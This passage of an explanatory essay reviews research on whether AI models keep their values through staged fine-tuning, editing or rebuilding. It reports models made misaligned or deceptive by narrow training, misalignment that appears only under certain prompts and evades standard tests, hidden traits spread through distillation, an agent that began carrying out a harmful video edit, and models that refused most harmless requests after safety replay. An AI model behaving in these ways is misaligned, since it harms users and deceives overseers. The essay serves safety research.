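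Peter Hase and colleagues argued in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that model editing is a form of belief revision and has the same unsolved problems. If someone edits a model to believe that the Costas have moved to the next valley, it is hard to say which of its beliefs about their school, jobs and nearest post office should also change. They built a set of partly artificial facts for which they could calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe after each edit. Their edits changed the target fact but carried over poorly to related facts. A test that rewards keeping other answers unchanged can miss this failure, because some of those answers should have changed.

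A long series of edits can do more damage than any single edit. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), edited one fact after another in the same models, which slowly lost earlier edits and general skills and then suddenly collapsed. *AlphaEdit* (2025), by Fang and colleagues, reduces the damage by restricting each edit to directions that leave the edited layer's output unchanged on a sample of knowledge to preserve. Like A-GEM, it depends on what the sample includes.

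### Training as iterated belief change

*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) connects training to the logic of belief change more directly. Aravanis considers networks with binary inputs and an output that is rounded to 0 or 1. Each combination of inputs corresponds to a possible world, and the worlds where the network outputs 1 define a belief set. When training changes any of these rounded outputs, it changes the belief set.

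In one of Aravanis's examples, a network learns to output 1 if at least two of its three inputs, a, b and c, are 1. At first it outputs 1 for all eight combinations, which corresponds to having no opinion. It then learns "a or b or c", then "a or b", and finally the correct rule. Aravanis proves that a lexicographic revision followed by a contraction can describe each step in such a series, provided the series meets a condition on how the outputs change. In his other example, a network learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones using 30 small images, and classified 29 of them correctly by the end of training.

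The theorem applies to a very narrow setting, and its condition narrows it further. Each version of the network may differ from a later version only on inputs where every earlier version also differed from that later version. An output can therefore change at most once during training. A network that learned an answer and then lost it would change that output twice, so the theorem excludes the usual form of catastrophic forgetting by assumption.

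The theorem also doesn't show that training makes minimal changes. Aravanis chooses the sentences for each revision and contraction after seeing what the network did. In earlier work, he proved that a version of the amnesic policy, combined with a matching contraction, can describe every update of such a network without the extra condition. If even that policy fits every update, we can infer little from the existence of a logical description about how much of its earlier learning a network keeps.

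## Do safety and values survive a series of small training steps?

A developer who fine-tunes a language model usually wants to teach it a task without changing its standards of conduct. One standard that is easy to test is refusing harmful requests, which developers train most assistants to do. In recent experiments, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out, rose even after harmless training. Developers can prevent most of this rise, but other kinds of conduct can change a great deal even when refusals hardly change.

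### Three harmless tasks in a row

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. For each task, they trained a small addition to the weights and merged it into the model before starting the next. They tried all six task orders and tested the models on 240 harmful requests, using an automated classifier to judge the responses.

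| Task order | Mistral: final attack success rate | Llama: final attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 33.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 27.9% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |

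Every task order left both models less safe than before, with an average final rate of 68.7% for Mistral and 33.5% for Llama. The last task made a large difference, and the orders that ended with science questions reduced safety the most. But a task's effect also depended on what came before it. Science questions raised Llama's rate only to 10.4% when they came first, whereas the two orders that ended with them finished at an average of 47.7%.

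Most of the damage came with the first task. Averaged over the six orders, Mistral's rate was 64.3% after one task, 70.8% after two and 68.7% after three. Llama's was 23.2%, 29.7% and 33.5%. A later harmless task sometimes undid part of the damage. In one order, Mistral's rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% when it was trained to write code.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not train a model on all three tasks at once, so these results do not show whether one large change would have been safer. Their figures for code alone allow a rough comparison. After training on 5,000 code examples in a single stage, the attack success rate was 59.2% for Mistral and 30.4% for Llama. When they split 5,000 code examples into three successive stages, the rate was higher for Mistral, at 69.6%, and slightly lower for Llama, at 28.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no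 sign that smaller stages are safer in themselves.

### Preserving the original or making it stricter

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then repeated the training with 500 safety examples mixed into each task. These were 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers. They tried supervised replay, in which the model learned to give the stored responses, and distillation, in which it learned to match the scores the original model had given those responses. They also tried the two together. The table gives averages over three of the six orders. OR-Bench-Hard and XSTest are collections of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

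| Model and training | Harmful requests carried out | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Plain training | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| Plain training | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
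| Supervised replay | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Distillation | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

Compared with the original Mistral, supervised replay cut the attack success rate by 51.1 points and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests on OR-Bench-Hard by 53.4 points. Distillation changed these rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points.

If preservation means that the successor behaves like the original, distillation preserved Mistral but supervised replay did not. Supervised replay made the model stricter and took it much further from its original behaviour than plain training, which had changed the same two measures by 17.5 and 9.1 points.

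That may still be what a developer wants. The original Mistral carried out about half of the harmful requests, and distillation preserved most of that fault. Distillation also preserved Llama's tendency to refuse nearly three quarters of the harmless requests on OR-Bench-Hard, which plain training had mostly removed. Keeping a model close to its original also preserves the original's mistakes, just as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent protects a wrongly specified utility function.

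Supervised replay made Mistral better at following the first half of the principle "refuse harm and help with everything else", but worse at following the second. Similarly, the charity's trustees would not say that their agent had become more faithful to its rules if it stopped fraud by rejecting every unusual application.

How strict the model became also depended on who chose the examples. When 50% of the 500 examples were harmless requests, instead of 30%, Mistral's refusal rate on the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard was 11 to 15 percentage points lower in the two orders tested, and its attack success rate was 1 to 6 points higher.

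Two other measurements did not reveal these differences. The models learned the three tasks about equally well with or without the safety examples, so a developer who checked only task scores would not have noticed that Mistral now refused most of the harmless requests on OR-Bench-Hard. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also compared each trained model with the original on the direction of the internal activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, where a score of 1 means the same direction. Mistral scored 0.98 after distillation, 0.74 after plain training and 0.72 after supervised replay. The last two scores are similar, even though plain training made the model more willing to carry out harmful requests and supervised replay made it far less willing.

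Automated classifiers judged all the responses, and no human checked the classifiers' errors. A shorter test on a third model, Gemma-2-9B, showed the same contrast between supervised replay and distillation.

### What distillation preserves depends on the original

Alssum and colleagues had tested the same kind of distillation in December 2025, and it brought the attack success rate close to zero. The results probably differ because of the model they copied. They first trained a LLaMA2-7B model on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals, and used the resulting model as the original. They then trained it on one new task. The table shows the results for two of their three tasks, with the attack success rate averaged over three collections of harmful requests.

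| Method | Attack success rate after maths | Maths score | Attack success rate after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
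| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 20.1% |

MagMax combines the weight changes from safety training and the new task by keeping the larger change for each weight. Refresh Learning replays safety examples and makes the network forget a little before each learning step. Plain training on the third task, judging whether film reviews were positive, led to an attack success rate of only 6.2%, so the danger varies greatly between harmless tasks.

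The methods that protected behaviour did better than those that worked directly on the weights. With elastic weight consolidation, for example, the model still carried out 44.8% of harmful requests after maths training. This pattern agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that changes in a network's outputs predict forgetting better than changes in its weights.

Alssum and colleagues also mixed harmful requests and responses into the maths data, as a malicious customer of a fine-tuning service might. The table shows how the attack success rate changed as the share of harmful examples grew.

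| Harmful share of the data | Plain training | Learning without Forgetting | Dark Experience Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 76.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 84.8% | 59.9% | 4.8% |

Learning without Forgetting compares the new model with the old one only on the new data, and its protection collapsed when 20% of that data was harmful. Its results with 10% harmful data may be unreliable, because its attack success rates in the main comparisons are identical for clean and poisoned data on all three tasks, which could be a copying error.

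Dark Experience Replay, which uses stored safety examples, preserved safety much better. Even with 50 stored examples instead of 250, the attack success rate was only 3.5% at a 10% harmful share. But the model refused an average of 14.4% of harmless requests across three collections, compared with 1.3% after plain training.

### When the model makes its own training data

In these experiments, people chose the training data. A model that improves itself may choose its own data, and then nobody may think to add safety examples. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them, and earns rewards when a computer confirms that its solutions work.

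Four models became less safe. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The drop was larger for requests to write malicious code. One coding model's refusal rate on these fell from 31.3% to 0.6%, and another's fell from 32.5% to 5.0%.

Shao and colleagues also ran the training themselves for 200 steps on two of the models, measuring safety every ten steps. Safety trended downward, and they concluded that the damage was cumulative. A small, constant pressure in one direction would be expected to have this effect, and the training rewarded working code but never refusals. They then gave one of the models extra safety training, which raised its share of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before the original training.

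These models may not have had firm standards to lose, because they started from versions that had been trained to predict text or code but not yet to act as chat assistants. Some of their safe responses may have been failed attempts to help, which would become rarer as the models got better at completing tasks.

There is clearer evidence of a lost standard in a computer-using agent. After it trained on tasks built around its own recent failures, its rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. It had refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media, but after the training it started editing the video. Shao and colleagues also found safety problems in agents whose weights stayed fixed while their memory, tools or procedures changed.

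### The stage at which a model acquires its stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied values other than refusing harm, measuring them by the positions a model takes on disputed questions. They asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. They repeated this throughout post-training, the stage that turns a network that predicts text into an assistant.

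Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues found that this stage had the largest effect on the models' stances, and that the effect came early. When a Llama model with 3 billion weights trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when it trained on Alpaca, a collection of artificial instructions and responses. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers mostly use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, so these stances were a side effect.

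The next stage is preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues report that it caused little or no further change with two standard collections of pairs. That summary fits their results on abortion, where no tabulated stance moved by more than 13 points, better than those on climate change, where one method raised support by 27 points. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, since the two responses in most pairs differed in style but took similar positions.

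To check this, Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of responses, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When they marked the supportive responses as better, support for immigration rose by 53 points with direct preference optimisation (DPO) but did not change with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO penalises the model for moving away from the version that entered this stage, and stances moved more when the researchers weakened the penalty. The penalty limits change, but it also preserves whatever values the previous stage left behind, including those that nobody chose.

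These results weaken the idea that a gradual process changes values gradually. A model can acquire most of a stance in a short part of its training and then keep it through thousands of further steps.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Small training steps would be safer if training on a narrow task changed a model's behavior only on that task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found an exception, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praise for dictators and suggestions to commit crimes.

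*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model in the original study gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The insecure code was nearly the same in the harmful and educational versions, so the model seems to have generalized a lesson about what kind of assistant would write it.

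Nadaf tested this idea on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. He had the original model process the same responses twice, once attributed to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. The differences shared a component across four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code. When Nadaf blocked this component during fine-tuning on bad data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model raised them to as much as 45.4%. Blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so this is not yet a practical remedy.

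This would explain how narrow training can have broad effects. The network already has a representation of what kind of speaker it is, and many of its answers depend on that representation, so changing it resembles a revision near the centre of Quine's web. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helps predict how misaligned its answer to a given question will be afterwards.

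The outcome is much harder to predict from the first training step. In Nadaf's model, the first step on insecure code pushed towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the educational version. But a step on harmless conversation pushed in that direction more than the insecure code did. After 375 steps, the models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers at least as often as those trained on insecure code. Checking each step would therefore have been a poor way to tell which training was dangerous.

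How much narrow training changes a model's broader conduct also varies between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, most of them narrow sets of bad examples, and measured eight kinds of misconduct on unrelated subjects. They scored each change as a share of the room left for getting worse. For example, a rise in a model's rate of deception from 60% to 80% would score 0.5, because it covers half of the remaining 40 points. The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's score may reflect a loss of ability, and Qwen's unusual architecture may have limited what the fine-tuning could change. Larger models were not consistently safer.

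### Reversing the damage or hiding it

In the logic of iterated revision, the postulate C2 ensures that an agent regains its old beliefs if it immediately reverses a change. Fine-tuning offers no such guarantee. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 examples of sound advice seemed to undo the misalignment caused by the risky advice, and the second round of risky advice no longer affected the model. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the lengths were similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

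A fix for misalignment can also be incomplete in a way that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when instructed to write its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time after training on 20% insecure code, and 25.0% of the time after training on 90%.

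In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained the model on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, one of which came from a user bored on a road trip. When they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. They also trained models on insecure code and then on harmless conversations. Some misalignment remained after 10,000 harmless examples when the question resembled the code training.

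This matters for a series of changes because each later stage can make the model appear to have recovered from an earlier one. The same may happen with replay if some of the new data is harmful, since a low attack success rate on a standard test may mean either that the model has kept its standards or that it has learned to drop them only in some situations.

### How far refusals can stand in for values

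A rise in the attack success rate is good evidence that a model's behaviour has got worse, at least for the kinds of request tested. A fall is harder to interpret, because the model may have become better at recognising harm or may refuse more requests of every kind. Measuring how often it refuses harmless requests distinguishes these cases, as it did for Mistral.

A model's other values may change even when neither rate does. Rao and colleagues tested their misaligned models on StrongREJECT, a standard collection of harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment. The models treated openly harmful requests largely as before, but their answers to innocent questions were misaligned. Domingues and colleagues found a similar gap. The table gives the change in refusals in percentage points, and the other changes on their scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible rate).

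| Model | Change in refusals | Deception | Made-up facts | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.3 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.1 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +2.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.9 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Both Gemma models refused slightly more often after the training and also deceived much more. The average change in refusals may be small partly because a well-behaved model would answer many of the test questions. The deception scores also need some caution, since the models already had deception rates of 46% to 70% before the training, so a modest rise covers much of the remaining distance to 100%. Even so, a developer who tracked only refusals would have judged both Gemma models at least as safe as before.

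Measuring a single misalignment score instead of refusals helps only partly. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions from the original experiment. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misconduct, most often deception.

Stances are also a limited measure of values. The neutral answers that models learned from WildChat may reflect the chatbot's cautious style in those conversations, and a model that declines to take sides on immigration may still favour one side when it has to make a decision. If a value is a standard for ranking outcomes, it would show most clearly in choices between two good things, as when the charity's agent must either fund the neediest valley or spread its grants across districts.

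Neither of the replay experiments included such choices. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured harmful compliance, needless refusals and skill at the new tasks, as did Alssum and colleagues. The two teams found that distillation can keep a model's refusals close to those of the original, but did not test whether it also preserves the model's honesty, stances or priorities.

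## Does training a replacement from scratch carry values over more faithfully?

A developer can train a new model instead of fine-tuning the old one again. The new model can learn from the old model's training data, from material written to fit a description of the desired values, or from the old model's outputs (distillation). Developers often combine these methods, but each carries over something different.

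| Kind of replacement | What the new model inherits | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the same data | Whatever the data determine | Habits the data left open, and any later corrections |
| Training toward a written description | Values that someone put into words | Values nobody wrote down, and the intended meaning of the words |
| Distilling the old model | The old model's behaviour on the chosen examples | Its behaviour in other cases |

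### Retraining on the same data

Suppose the charity trains a network on its past decisions, and poorer families always wrote longer letters. The network scores each applicant by w₁ × poverty + w₂ × letter length, with the two measures scaled so that they were equal in every past case. Any two weights that add up to 1 then reproduce the past decisions perfectly. Training changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the gap between them stays at its random starting value. One run might end with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another with 0.1 and 0.9. A very poor family that writes two lines would score about 0.9 with the first network and 0.1 with the second.

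D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar kinds of examples. Such models may behave very differently on other kinds. To test for this, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. All 50 classified about 75.9% of standard test images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, their average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about twenty times as large.

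They found similar variation in language models. They trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, from different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times for later tasks. The seeds at both stages affected how much the resulting models relied on gender stereotypes. A difference in reliance on stereotypes is closer to a difference in values than a misread photograph is, and a developer who checked only average accuracy would have missed it.

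Inherited weights therefore have an advantage where the data don't settle a question. If the charity's first network has weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and new cases still pair poverty with long letters, fine-tuning on those cases doesn't push the network to change that balance. Retraining from scratch sets the balance at random again. But if the old network happened to have weights of 0.1 and 0.9, fine-tuning would preserve those too, and the charity would have to retrain from scratch for a chance at a better balance.

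### Right answers that the new model gets wrong

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and its replacement gets wrong. Average accuracy can hide negative flips, because new successes offset them. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of image classifier twice on the same data. The error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, yet on 6.44% of all test images the first classifier was right and the second was wrong.

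Yan and colleagues reduced these flips with a form of distillation, training the second classifier to match the first one's raw scores as well as the correct labels, with extra weight on images that the first had classified correctly. The flip rate fell to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only slightly, to 30.47%. A network that inherits no weights can thus keep most of its predecessor's good decisions if it is trained to match the predecessor's scores. But the method needs labels to identify which old decisions were good, and many questions of value have no agreed answers.

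Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured flips between real language model releases. The table covers MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). "Lost" is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Update | MMLU-Pro: change in accuracy | MMLU-Pro: lost | GSM8K: change in accuracy | GSM8K: lost |
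|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

These rates look much higher than those for image classifiers partly because Yan and colleagues divided by all test images. The first update's rate on MMLU-Pro would be 12.2% by their method. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since Qwen 2.5 got only 41.5% of the questions right and the flips were concentrated among the answers it had been least confident in. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports flip rates above 60% in some updates, and more flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one.

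We can't tell from the figures whether rebuilding causes more flips than further training. Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 have wider internal layers than the models they replaced, so their developers could not simply have continued training the old weights. In the other three pairs, the layers are equally wide, so the newer model could have been made either way. On MMLU-Pro, both groups lost about a quarter or slightly more of their correct answers.

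### Training toward a written description

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, a long description of the values it wants its general-access Claude models to have. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the previous version listed standalone principles, while the new one explains the reasons for them. The company argues that a model needs to understand those reasons to apply broad principles in unforeseen situations. The new constitution keeps a few fixed rules, such as never giving significant help with a bioweapons attack, and Anthropic grants that specific rules can make behaviour more predictable and easier to test.

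In the charity example, a successor told only to "reject late applications" has no guidance when the flood closes the post offices. If the rule adds "because we must know the total demand before dividing the budget", the successor has reason to accept late applications that arrive before the division. A stated reason therefore preserves some of a rule's purpose, though a successor can also use it to justify exceptions that the trustees would reject.

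A model trained this way gets its values from more than the text. Claude models use the constitution to write conversations and responses and to rank possible responses, and Anthropic can then use this material to train later versions. If a model misunderstood a passage, its examples could pass the misunderstanding on even though the text stayed the same. How a model interprets the document also depends on pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. *Claude's Constitution* explains that it uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default. If the charity's specification told a new model to fund "need", the model would likewise start from the sense of the word it had learned in pretraining.

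Successive Claude models have followed Anthropic's constitution more closely. One comparison scored models on 15 aspects of the constitution, including honesty and ethics. Claude Mythos Preview did better than three earlier models on eight aspects and about as well as the best of them on the other seven, according to *Constitutional Adherence*, an online digest of Anthropic's results. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 followed the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6. In cybersecurity tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones.

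These scores measure faithfulness to the document, not to the previous model. Where the previous model fell short of the document, a successor has to depart from that model to score higher. If the trustees value the charity's written purpose more than their current agent's habits, that departure is an improvement. But if the agent has learned something useful that nobody wrote down, its replacement can lose it without scoring lower.

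Studies that compare model versions find such changes. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that successive releases in the same model family have different value profiles, and recommends that researchers always state which version they tested. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared default personality traits, such as the formality of a model's language. It found notable changes between versions of ChatGPT, even though they were released closer together than the versions in the other families. Neither comparison isolates the effect of rebuilding, since a new release can differ in its size, data and instructions as well as its starting weights.

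Anthropic also asked earlier Claude models for feedback on the constitution, which is a limited way of seeking the former self's approval. In a separate test, it showed four models the full text and asked each one 25 times whether it endorsed the text. *Claude's Constitution*, from the same online digest, reports that Mythos Preview said yes every time, while Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48% of responses and Haiku 4.5 in 16%. Endorsement is weak evidence that the values are good, because training on a text can teach a model to approve of it.

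### Distillation can transfer more than the examples contain

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seem unrelated to it. For example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. The student started from the same base model as the teacher and never saw the instruction, but it also came to favour owls.

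A simplified calculation suggests why the shared starting point matters. Let the student have weights θ and the teacher θ + δ, where the small difference δ includes the liking for owls. When both models continue a list of numbers, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where J records how much each weight affects the output. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is

ηJᵀJδ

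where η sets the length of the step. The part of this step that points along δ is proportional to ‖Jδ‖², which is never negative. So by imitating the teacher's numbers, the student also moves toward the teacher's weights. If the student had started from unrelated weights, most of the difference between the models would have nothing to do with owls, and moving closer to the teacher need not transfer that preference.

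In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the teacher and student models need to share. They used small language models, mostly with 160 million weights, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and how much training typically raised the animal's probability in those students.

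| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is far weaker without one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's instruction shifts its internal activity in a certain direction, and that the student learns to reproduce this shift. Part of that direction is specific to the model, so it has less effect in a different one. Transfer can also be imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes acquire a trait similar to the teacher's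 rather than the same one.

Researchers have disagreed about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the researchers' tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when the opening instructions matched those from its training, but in only 12.9% without those instructions.

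Feng, Springer and colleagues disputed the claim about LoRA in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026). They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, using the best learning rate for each method. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA addition, compared with 3% when they trained all the weights. But training all the weights transferred the preference when they used far more data, and Tang and colleagues also saw transfer with that method.

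Feng and colleagues also found that penalties which keep a student near its starting weights strengthened the transfer. Developers use these penalties to limit how much a model forgets its old skills, but the penalties could also help a hidden trait spread.

A student that shares the old model's starting point may inherit standards that no example mentions, along with faults that the developer tried to filter out. A student that starts from new random weights learns little beyond what the examples express, so the developer has to choose examples that cover everything worth keeping. Most of these experiments tested whether a liking for an animal transferred, and a priority between two principles may not transfer as easily.

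### The case for starting again

The simplest argument for rebuilding is that a patched model keeps every mistake that nobody has found. If the charity's agent once learned to give unmarried mothers lower scores, thirty patches on other subjects may leave that bias in place. A new model trained on corrected records avoids it, unless distillation from the old model brings it back.

Long training can also make a network worse at learning new tasks, a problem called loss of plasticity, which is different from forgetting old ones. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2023) trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks, one after another, and found that the loss can be severe. Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams found a related problem in 2020. Networks that continued from earlier training often did worse on new test examples than networks trained from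 scratch on all the same data.

Losing plasticity might help a network preserve its values, since new training changes it less effectively, but the network could still forget them. It would also be harder to correct. If the charity discovered after the thirtieth patch that the agent misjudged need, a new network might learn the right standard more easily than the old one.

Values added late in training also may not last. Ji and colleagues studied this in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), using versions of a model from two successive stages of alignment, the training that gives a model its intended standards of conduct. Training the later version on the earlier stage's data produced a lower loss than training the earlier version on the later stage's data, for every model and dataset they tested. They concluded that undoing alignment is easier than adding it. This evidence is indirect,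 because one set of data may be easier to predict than the other.

They also found that further training in the opposite direction quickly returned aligned models to the behaviour they had learned in pretraining. They attribute this to pretraining's stronger influence, since it uses far more data than alignment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that, in that work, more deeply aligned models returned faster, and so did larger models, at least at first.

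This is a reason to distrust a series of patches to a model's values, since a later patch can easily undo an earlier one. But rebuilding the usual way doesn't avoid the problem, because a new model that goes through the same long pretraining and short alignment has equally shallow values. If the values that matter were already in the pretraining data, they should be fairly secure with either method.

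A developer could instead include the values in pretraining, which normally means starting again. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained a model toward a written constitution from the first token. Compared with a model given ordinary pretraining, it followed the constitution better and ranked values differently. So a rebuild may give a model firmer values, but they are the ones its developer wrote down, which may differ from its predecessor's.

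### What a fair comparison would hold constant

No published experiment appears to have tested whether fine-tuning in stages or training from scratch better preserves a model's values when everything else is equal. In a fair test, researchers would start with one model and one list of changes, then fine-tune some copies of the model in stages and train other networks of the same size from new random weights.

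Both groups would need access to the same data, including the original training data, and would have to learn the changes equally well. Otherwise a model could appear to preserve its values only because it had learned less. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* shows how strict this matching can be. Its constitution-trained model did not learn from documents marked as harmful, but the researchers left those documents in its training batches so that the batches would exactly match the ordinary model's. Both models started from scratch, however, so the experiment tested the effect of training content, not of inherited weights.

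The researchers would also have to separate inheritance from checking, which requires at least four groups.

| | No anchor | Original model as an anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | Plain fine-tuning in stages | Fine-tuning in stages, with distillation from the original |
| New random weights | Training from scratch on the data | Training from scratch, with distillation from the original |

Comparing the top left group with the bottom right would mix up the effects of rebuilding and anchoring, because of the two, only the rebuilt group would have an anchor. To test step size as well, the researchers would need further groups that learned all the changes in one stage.

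The amount of computation is harder to equalise. If the researchers count only computation done after the original model was finished, a rebuild uses far more than a patch. If they also count the original training, the totals may be similar. They could report the results both ways.

The researchers should then ask the models to choose between two good things, in both familiar and unfamiliar situations. They would compare each answer with the original model's, and separately with the written description if there is one. They could repeat the test after some harmless further training to see which group's values last longer.

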